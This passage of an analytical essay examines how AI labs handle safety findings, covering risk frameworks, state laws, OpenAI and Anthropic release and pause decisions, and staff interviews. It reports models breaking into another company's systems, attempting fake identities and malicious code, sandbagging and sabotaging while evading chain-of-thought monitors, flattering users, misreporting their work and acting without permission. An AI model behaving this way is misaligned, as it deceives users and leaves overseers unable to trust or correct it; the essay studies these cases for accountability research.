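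Outside researchers have noticed the same problem. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, warns that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing its risks, especially now that risks appear during development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outside testers have mostly examined models before deployment and through external interfaces, although the risk depends on how developers use and govern the models internally.

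Tests before deployment can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model built for long tasks, saw failures that its existing tests had not captured, and paused access. A safety team with a veto over internal deployment might well have approved this model, because it would have seen no reason to object in the test results. A right to stop a model already in use would have been more useful.

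*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes an automatic delay. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, and for a fixed number of days afterwards could use that version only for safety testing. The wait might start at ten days and rise to as many as 90. The auditor could allow an exception in an emergency, such as an attack by another AI model.

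A big advantage of this proposal is that the safety team would not have to persuade anybody to wait. It would also make late findings less common, because everyone would know in advance when testing had to end. But after the ten days, the lab can use the model whatever the tests have found, unless somebody has the authority to stop it. annawang also chose not to block the training of the next version during the wait, partly because blocking it would lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing. The lab could therefore have a stronger model half finished by the time it was allowed to use the weaker one.

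### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of these documents. Most of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

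The median score for governance, which covers who decides and who checks, was 20%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This gap of 55 percentage points was the largest of the four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, whereas the methods for analysing AI risks are still under development. A lab could give someone a veto immediately, but learning to measure deception in a model takes research. Weak rules on authority are therefore more likely to be a choice than weak rules on testing.

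Very few labs had a risk officer like those at the banks, and the median score on this criterion was zero. Only Anthropic described such a position in detail, which earned it 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (which published its framework as xAI) scored at or near zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which employees check whether a company follows its own rules.

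Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, is clear that the chief executive decides and that the Safety Advisory Group has no veto. Clear rules make it easier to hold someone responsible afterwards, but they don't necessarily give safety staff more power.

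These scores need some caution. Siméon Campos, one of the scorers, was also the lead author of the work that supplied the benchmark, and other experts might have chosen different criteria. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies may not do what their documents promise. A lab could therefore score well for describing a risk officer even if that officer never objects to anything. In the bank studies, having a risk officer did little good by itself.

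The scores are also out of date for the three best-known labs. Anthropic has since completely rewritten the policy that scored 34%. Google DeepMind updated its announcement in April 2026, and OpenAI published an additional framework in May and began rewriting its main one in August. Labs also borrow from each other, which can quickly spread both good ideas and loopholes. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with some of the criteria it uses to choose which dangers to track, and notes that its own two main reports parallel Anthropic's.

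### The legal floor

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI safety, and none gives a safety team the right to stop a model. California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. One purpose is to collect evidence for better policies later.

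| Law | In force | What it requires of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

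The dates and deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois law is the first state law to require such audits.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least every three months. This helps with the delivery step, since a manager can no longer be sure of keeping a warning from the board, but the board can still read the warning and disagree.

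The law also gives a lab's own framework some legal force. A large developer that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. According to TNW, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year by August 2026. The maximum fine for one violation equals about 13 minutes of that revenue, so the embarrassment would probably matter more than the money.

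California enforces the rules that each lab writes for itself, including those on who has authority to stop a model. OpenAI's published procedure allows its chief executive to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, so he would not break the company's rules by doing so. A lab that promised its safety team a veto and then ignored it would be in a worse legal position than one that never promised it. The law may therefore discourage labs from giving safety teams strong rights in writing, even if they would be willing to grant them informally.

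OpenAI sets out its legal obligations and its wider promises in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, including practices beyond what the law requires. The second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is for regulators and counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. It applies to smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, rather than thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

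But the legal document mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from a model that gets around human oversight. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not explicitly require OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level. If OpenAI broke its promise to halt, California might therefore have no violation to punish. Changes to the legal document do get more scrutiny, since OpenAI must present important ones to a board committee and publish them with reasons within 30 days.

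According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to go further than these laws by making the labs' voluntary frameworks mandatory and having auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforce them. A safety lead would then have outside support, as a bank's risk officer does from a regulator. But this would help her only if the mandatory rules required more than the current ones, which let a lab do almost anything its chief executive has approved.

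### Rights that nobody can see in use

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone at a lab uses the right to stop a model. OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, but only internally. It publishes its reasons for major deployments, though it may shorten or redact them. It has not promised to disclose when the group advises against a release and is overruled.

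Even with a complete record of vetoes, a reader of the published rule could not tell whether the veto works. Suppose a safety lead has had a veto for three years and has never used it. Engineers may have fixed every serious problem early because they knew she could block them, in which case the veto works very well. Or she may have wanted to use it twice but held back because she thought she would lose her job.

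Informal power can also make a lab more cautious than its rules require. A chief executive who always follows the safety team's advice gives the team something close to a veto. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's argument suggests that this may last only until following the advice means giving up too much. It may also end when a new chief executive arrives.

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026 shows how little an outsider can learn even when a lab acts. OpenAI's framework specifies who advises, who decides and that the board can reverse the decision. Kahn quotes the company's assurance that "people" still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, but TNW pointed out later that month that OpenAI had not said which people decided on the slowdown. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it and persuaded a reluctant chief executive, or the chief executive may have wanted it before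 the group met.

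## Decisions on record: what happened after safety findings were reported

Labs and reporters have published enough about a handful of decisions to trace the safety finding behind each one through most of the five steps. These decisions date from 2025 and 2026, and most are OpenAI's. The lab's motive is usually the hardest thing to establish. A lab that holds back a model after a bad test result may have taken the result seriously, but it may also have had newspapers, senators or investors in mind.

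### An update that felt "slightly off"

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

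OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of the testing before the launch. OpenAI ran automated tests, tried the model out on a small number of users, and had experienced staff spend time talking to it. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the model, but some of the staff reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the testers explicitly called the problem sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The testers had noticed a problem without correctly identifying it, so managers had to weigh a vague unease against two sets of encouraging numbers.

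The user trial was also a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this helped weaken the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy back. The trial then tested, in effect, whether users liked the model, and a model that has learned to please people will do well on such a test.

The testers' doubts did reach the people who made the decision. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of those doubts alone, but launched it because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". The blogger Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the trial over the testers. That criticism is fair in hindsight, but OpenAI does not say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about every update, ignoring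 them would have been less careless than it looks.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and other early signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was complete about five days after the first users got the update. It was probably easier than most withdrawals of a model already in use, because OpenAI had the old version ready and the fault was bad for the product as well as for users, so nobody had to choose between safety and business.

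OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches.

### OpenAI's training pause

During an internal test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI learned of it a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

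OpenAI restarted work slowly. It checked each kind of work separately and moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. The largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August, after the new security requirements were in place. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra's cyber skills as reasons for the two-week pause, but the dates suggest that the incident alone started it. On 18 August OpenAI wrote about those two weeks in the past tense, so the pause had probably begun by 4 August. The company did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the night of 6 August.

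The same dates make it hard to attribute the original decision to pause to pressure from Senator Bernie Sanders. TechSpot points out that OpenAI announced the pause just over a week after Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. The pause was probably well under way when he made the threat, though the threat may have encouraged OpenAI to announce it or to keep the largest run on hold.

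Other pressures came early enough to have influenced the decision. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, but would not require them to pause training. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second break-in would have been hard to explain to investors.

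In its account of the pause, OpenAI says only that "we" ordered it. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios took this as a sign that Astra was misaligned, but two weeks later OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model so far. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, publicly explained the new rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

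The expensive pause shows that OpenAI can stop important work quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that executives listen to warnings, because the harm had already happened. The safety function had also failed at the first step, because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools.

### GPT-6 Astra, released with safeguards

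Testers found the danger in Astra before anyone had reported harm from it. The day after concluding that the model might be Critical, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its new security rules and announced that it was monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. Technology monitors' findings have probably rarely led to changes within a day.

OpenAI took longer to establish what Astra could do. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of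 an operating system from an ordinary user's account. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, about four weeks after the first warning. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers, and added monitoring that could stop suspicious actions. In OpenAI's testing, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra did not refuse the remaining 8.5%, though other safeguards might have caught those. In another test, the models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Sol tried to do this in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

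The finding changed the conditions of the release, but its effect on the date is harder to measure. A spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and because OpenAI then took extra time over safety. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face incident started a broader shift in how the labs thought about scaling safely. A few months earlier, the same test results might have led to a shorter delay.

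OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing Astra. About a week after the launch, the product was using so much computing power that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company with such a popular product has good reason to prefer safeguards that allow a launch, much as Kodak preferred digital products that kept people buying film. OpenAI did at least test whether its compromise worked.

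A different finding about the same model, Astra, had much less effect. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before they answer. It found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI published these findings and released the model while continuing to investigate.

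That decision can be defended, since these results came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to hide, and Astra broke fewer rules than Sol without such instructions. But OpenAI was relying on monitoring as one of its safeguards for the release. One likely reason for the difference in treatment is that the *Preparedness Framework* sets a threshold for cyber capability and lists in advance the consequences of reaching it. Being hard to monitor is not one of the three areas the framework tracks, so somebody would have had to argue for a delay.

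### GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, GPT-6.2 Astra released

OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

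OpenAI cancelled the launch only days or weeks before it was due. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* called this a delay, but Zeff reports that OpenAI was abandoning the release and would instead work on the safety of later models.

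Of the decisions described here, this one best supports the view that a safety team's findings can stop a release. OpenAI kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o episode to let poor honesty results block a launch, even though no one had reported harm from GPT-6.1 and the framework has no threshold for deception.

The test results probably prompted the decision, but other circumstances made it easier to accept. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than four weeks earlier, so customers already had a new model, and OpenAI was short of the computing power to serve them. Prominent resignations had drawn attention to AI risk. According to Siddiqui, Altman had already talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. OpenAI also expected its later models to be more capable still, so it was giving up a few weeks' lead rather than a whole generation of products.

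OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. It is hard to tell what OpenAI had fixed in between. The report's main findings, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last version OpenAI had released, rather than with the version it had shelved.

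In that comparison, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests, particularly those on long practical tasks, which suggests that OpenAI had fixed most of what went wrong in GPT-6.1. But GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which sounds like a milder form of the dishonesty that was part of the reason GPT-6.1 was stopped. It was also easier to trick into giving harmful answers at first. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the model would refuse, which Mowshowitz thinks solved part of the problem.

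OpenAI may have a consistent standard that allows small regressions but not large ones. It may also have been less willing to shelve a second model in a row, especially when it could advertise better results at lower cost, as it did in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Scores for GPT-6.1 on the same tests would settle much of this.

Mowshowitz has a more basic objection, that matching GPT-6 is not good enough because he thinks that model was already rather misaligned. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its real behaviour may be worse than GPT-6's despite an equal score, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

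### Anthropic's pause

One of the findings behind Anthropic's decision came from an outside tester, the AI Security Institute. Axios reported that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cybersecurity tests. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions.

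Anthropic then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company concluded that Mythos 5 had kept assuming it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. It built a system that automatically blocks apparent escape attempts and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, so part of its response predated the incidents, which became public in late July.

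Anthropic disclosed the pause at the start of September. The pause lasted several weeks, so it had probably begun by mid-August. At that time, according to Axios, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic may have meant that it did not need to slow down overall, but anyone relying on its public statements at the time would have got the wrong impression.

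Anthropic dropped its duty to pause in February 2026, so no rule seems to have forced it to stop when it paused about six months later. That counts against the suspicion that it would never pause by choice. But OpenAI was pausing at around the same time, so Anthropic risked less of its position by doing so.

As with OpenAI, the finding was one of several influences on the company's decision. The tests had caused public embarrassment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and some people in the industry credited an open letter in which more than 1,100 AI lab employees asked for a way to slow development. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the pauses were a good first step but that labs needed predictable, verifiable rules instead of "ad hoc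 decisions to slow down".

### Compared with older technology monitoring

The GPT-4o update is the case most like the technology monitoring of the 1970s and 1980s. OpenAI already had researchers studying whether people were becoming emotionally dependent on its models, but it had not made their work part of the launch process. Similarly, first-generation monitoring produced findings that did not get beyond the laboratory. The decision also had the typical weakness of the second generation, because OpenAI gave most weight to what its customers wanted in the short term.

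In 2026, by contrast, safety findings reached people who could act on them, sometimes within a day, and those people stopped training runs and cancelled a launch. OpenAI also added an alignment test that can block a model before staff start using it, according to its overview of Astra. Building the test into the process is close to what the third generation recommended, and it means no one has to find a willing reader for each report.

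Events may still have mattered more than reports. Kodak's managers took digital photography seriously after Sony demonstrated a camera without film, and the labs took the security of their training more seriously after their own models attacked somebody. GPT-6.1 is the main exception, though it came at the end of a summer full of incidents. If a safety team's warnings only work after an accident, they are of limited use against a danger whose first accident could be a catastrophe.

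The loss of monitorability looks more like the old pattern. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and GPT-6.2 was better than Astra at evading the monitors in some tests. Both times, OpenAI's staff found the problem, the company published the finding, and the model went on sale. The loss is gradual and will matter more for future models than for the current one, and second-generation companies were bad at using findings of that kind. OpenAI says that preserving its ability to read the models' reasoning is a core research goal, but Mowshowitz sees no sign of a plan to fix the problem.

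### Decisions that stay private

These cases are not a fair sample of the labs' decisions. The public tends to hear about a safety finding when something goes wrong, when somebody leaks it, or when a lab wants credit for acting on it. It seldom hears about an ordinary launch where a tester raised a concern and an engineer quickly fixed the problem.

In the year after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. If users had not noticed the model's flattery, OpenAI would have had no reason to disclose that its testers had felt uneasy. Testers may have felt the same about other updates, and OpenAI may have listened to them or ignored them.

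Successes are public for a different reason. A training pause is more useful to a lab once people know about it, so labs have a reason to publicise their most impressive acts of caution. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) quotes experts and former government evaluators who think the companies are seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, just before they raise money on the stock market. An OpenAI spokesperson answered by pointing to the recent training pause, though this does not mean that OpenAI paused for the publicity.

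Suppose two labs each launch or shelve 40 models and updates in a year, and safety staff raise a concern about every one. Each lab shelves two models and announces it, and each overrules its staff about one model that then goes visibly wrong. Nobody outside the labs hears about the other 37 decisions at each. One lab fixes the problem in 28 of them and overrules its staff in 9, while the other fixes 3 and overrules its staff in 34. Newspapers report the same three outcomes for both labs, even though the safety team gets its way in 30 of 40 cases at one and 5 of 40 at the other.

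The lab that overruled 34 concerns would probably have more accidents eventually, but it might not have them within a year, and some of the concerns may have been mistaken. The public record could make labs look better or worse than they are, because it omits both the warnings they ignored without consequences and the problems they fixed quietly.

Even large decisions can stay private for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have disclosed their pauses only when the pauses were over or nearly over. A lab could pause for two weeks, or reject a pause its safety team had asked for, and never mention it.

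### The cases side by side

None of the published accounts establishes which individual made the final decision. The last column lists other pressures that could have influenced the outcome.

| Case | Finding | What the lab did | Time | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off | Released it, then withdrew it | About five days from first users to full withdrawal | Good test results and user ratings before launch, user feedback after it |
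| OpenAI's training pause, 2026 | A security incident, which OpenAI discovered a week late | Paused training and tightened security | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Harm to another company, a bill in Congress, a planned share sale |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Internal tests and experts pointed to Critical cyber capability | Added controls the next day, then released it with safeguards | About four weeks from warning to release | The earlier incident, and the commercial value of the model |
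| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers found more deception and more acting without permission | Shelved it | Days or weeks before the planned launch | Scarce computing power, public alarm, better models on the way |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Tests found more omissions in its reports and more ability to evade monitors | Released it with adjusted safeguards | Seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 | Better results at lower cost |
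| Anthropic's training pause, 2026 | Two incidents, one of them in an outside body's tests | Paused training and tightened security | Several weeks | OpenAI's pause, an open letter from staff, a planned share sale |

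## What safety staff say: interview research and public statements

Safety staff know about many decisions their labs keep private, including which warnings executives accepted and which they never answered. Since about 2019, researchers have interviewed people in similar jobs, mostly at companies that aren't AI labs. In 2026, several current and former employees of AI labs publicly criticized their employers.

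### 161 studies of responsible AI

Companies use the term "responsible AI" for work on whether their AI systems are fair, explainable, private and safe. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of the people who do this work. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, then followed citations until they found no new papers. They included only peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that contained evidence from people working in industry.

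Of the 161 papers in the review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and ask them about it, and only two included controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence of what staff experience but weak evidence of what causes it. Staff may say that a product would have been safer if their managers had listened, but hardly anyone has tested such claims.

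Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they reviewed. Microsoft sells AI products and has its own responsible-AI staff, which might have made the review gentler on companies. Even so, more than 120 of the papers they reviewed describe companies giving this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. This is a count of papers, not companies, and researchers who ask similar people similar questions tend to get similar answers.

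### From principles to procedures

Early studies often found a gap between a company's published AI principles and its engineers' daily work. Staff tested for bias after a scandal, or because one enthusiast insisted on it. Metcalf and colleagues (2019) found that some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for harmful biases. Researchers including Rakova and colleagues (2021), who interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, found that companies lacked a coherent policy and that jobs in responsible AI were insecure.

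Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) explain more of the mechanism in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, based on interviews with technology workers assigned to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and their results were hard to express in the metrics companies use to reward people. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on, so a worker who had spent a year winning over a product manager might have to start again with a new one. Those who raised problems anyway took considerable personal risk.

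Studies from about 2023 onward describe companies introducing more formal arrangements, including compulsory checklists, internal audits, oversight committees and specialised jobs. Some of the better evidence comes from Vaast (2025), who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees thought that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Interviewing the same people twice rules out a keener second group as the explanation, but the interviews still measure impressions rather than the companies' products.

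More procedures should reduce the gap between policy and practice, but a company can follow them all and still achieve little. Deng and colleagues suspect that this is already happening. Some staff fear that their work is turning into box-ticking. Some companies have made good documentation part of employees' performance targets, which gives staff a reason to finish a document whether or not anyone acts on it.

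### Time, skill and the right to decide

In discussing organisational support, Deng and colleagues write much more about time, staff and money than about who makes decisions. Product teams usually set the deadlines and budgets, and some participants had time only for a superficial check for bias. Companies assign their engineers to building models first. Leaders often resist calls for work that would cost money or delay a launch. This arrangement resembles second-generation technology intelligence, with product teams as the customers.

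Hadley and colleagues (2024) proposed algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects, as a way to clarify who is accountable. The clearest finding on authority is that these boards are rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a connection to the development process. Since these weaknesses can occur together, it is hard to tell which of them undermines the boards.

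Deng and colleagues recommend fixing all of them by giving named people explicit authority to decide, ways to escalate concerns, and a place in existing product reviews and launch approvals. This combines authority with the integration that technology management researchers favoured. The advice is sensible, but it rests on what staff say they need, because almost nobody has run an experiment on whether giving them authority changes the outcome.

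Staff without authority have to persuade, and the studies describe four ways to do it: making the work easier for everyone else, arguing that it protects profits and reputation in the long run, showing that customers want it, and pointing to regulation. Pointing to regulation works particularly well in companies that already have strong legal departments. An employee who can say that the regulator will object is in a similar position to a bank's risk officer. Managers who accept the argument from profit, however, may do only as much as looks good to customers.

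A right to block launches would not solve every problem the studies describe. More than 120 papers also report that people doing this work lack some of the knowledge it requires. Balayn and colleagues (2023), for example, found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to defend the model. Engineers also often have trouble explaining their results to managers, so the findings do not get through.

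The managers who turn staff down seldom appear in this research. Deng and colleagues note that most studies concentrate on engineers, responsible-AI specialists and designers, and they want researchers to talk to executives, lawyers and product managers too. One exception is Bughin (2024), who surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Their companies had trouble applying the guidelines that large technology firms publish, mainly because the guidelines did not match the stages of developing a product. Staff, by contrast, tend to blame their companies' priorities. Rohrbeck and Gemünden's study of foresight was stronger than most of this research in one respect, because it included the managers who were supposed to use the results.

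### How similar the jobs are

Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict risk or rank candidates, rather than models that generate text and act as agents. Deng and colleagues say researchers should study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind next, because the speed and stakes there may produce different problems.

Some of the findings probably apply to AI labs too. A fairness specialist at a bank and a safety tester at an AI lab both examine something another team wants to launch, usually on that team's timetable, and both have trouble proving their worth. I expect complaints about deadlines to be just as common at AI labs, where a new model may come out every few weeks.

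The largest difference is status. Responsible-AI teams in the studies are often badly understaffed, while leading labs compete for researchers who can work on the most capable models. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for a few of these researchers. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives must make safety a priority to keep their best researchers. After some researchers openly criticised a political group that supports the AI industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting bills in Illinois and California.

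This is real but informal authority, and few of the people in the 161 studies seem to have had anything like it. But Curi's examples are about politics rather than particular models. OpenAI told her that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. The influence also belongs to people whom a lab would struggle to replace, and not everyone who runs its safety tests is that hard to replace.

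In another respect, frontier safety staff are worse off. A fairer hiring tool is usually a better product, and some companies took explainability seriously only after customers asked for it. Few customers will ask a lab to make its model worse at hacking, so safety staff mostly can't use one of the four ways to persuade managers.

### Coxon blames the race, Robinson the culture

When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024).

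Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His main complaint, as summarised in the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), was that the two companies care more about beating each other and their foreign rivals to the most advanced model than about safety. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

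*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) describes Coxon as a pretraining researcher, meaning he worked on the first and largest stage of building a model. He could see how fast the models were improving and how people around him talked about it, but he did not work on a safety team and would not necessarily have known what happened to a safety report. His account is therefore better evidence about the pressure on a lab than about how it handles safety findings.

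Anthropic's leaders disputed little of this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and also called for the whole industry to slow down. paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts. If so, the warning had passed the first three of the five steps, and what remained was the decision. A chief executive who thinks that rivals will continue regardless may fully believe a warning and still continue.

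David Robinson left OpenAI less than a month later, after three and a half years. His case is closer to technology monitoring because he was responsible for delivering findings. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that the problem is the culture rather than a missing rule.

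Robinson explained this in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the models become more capable. Trial and error also changes a safety team's purpose. If a company expects to learn from accidents, it detects many problems only after they cause harm, and a warning based only on tests may seem premature.

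*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the departing staffer calling his colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He did not accuse them of bad faith, but said the company "sprints from one launch to the next", which leaves too little room for care. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Nuclear plant operators can also shut down the reactor themselves, so his comparison may imply a right to stop, though he emphasized culture.

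OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was ensuring that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days before Robinson made his argument. This slightly weakens his case, because it shows that the company does not always rush to launch. But OpenAI had already built the model and scheduled the launch before its researchers' concerns led it to cancel, and a more careful process might have found the problems sooner.

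Robinson's departure was one of several. Gizmodo lists Miles Brundage, who worked on OpenAI's readiness for very advanced AI and left in October 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health and left about a year later. OpenAI disbanded a team called Mission Alignment in February 2026. People leave jobs for many reasons, and each team may have had a good replacement. But if Ali and colleagues are right about the effects of reorganisations, this turnover weakens a safety function even when nobody intends it, because new people have to learn whom to tell and whom they can trust.

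### Three dismissals

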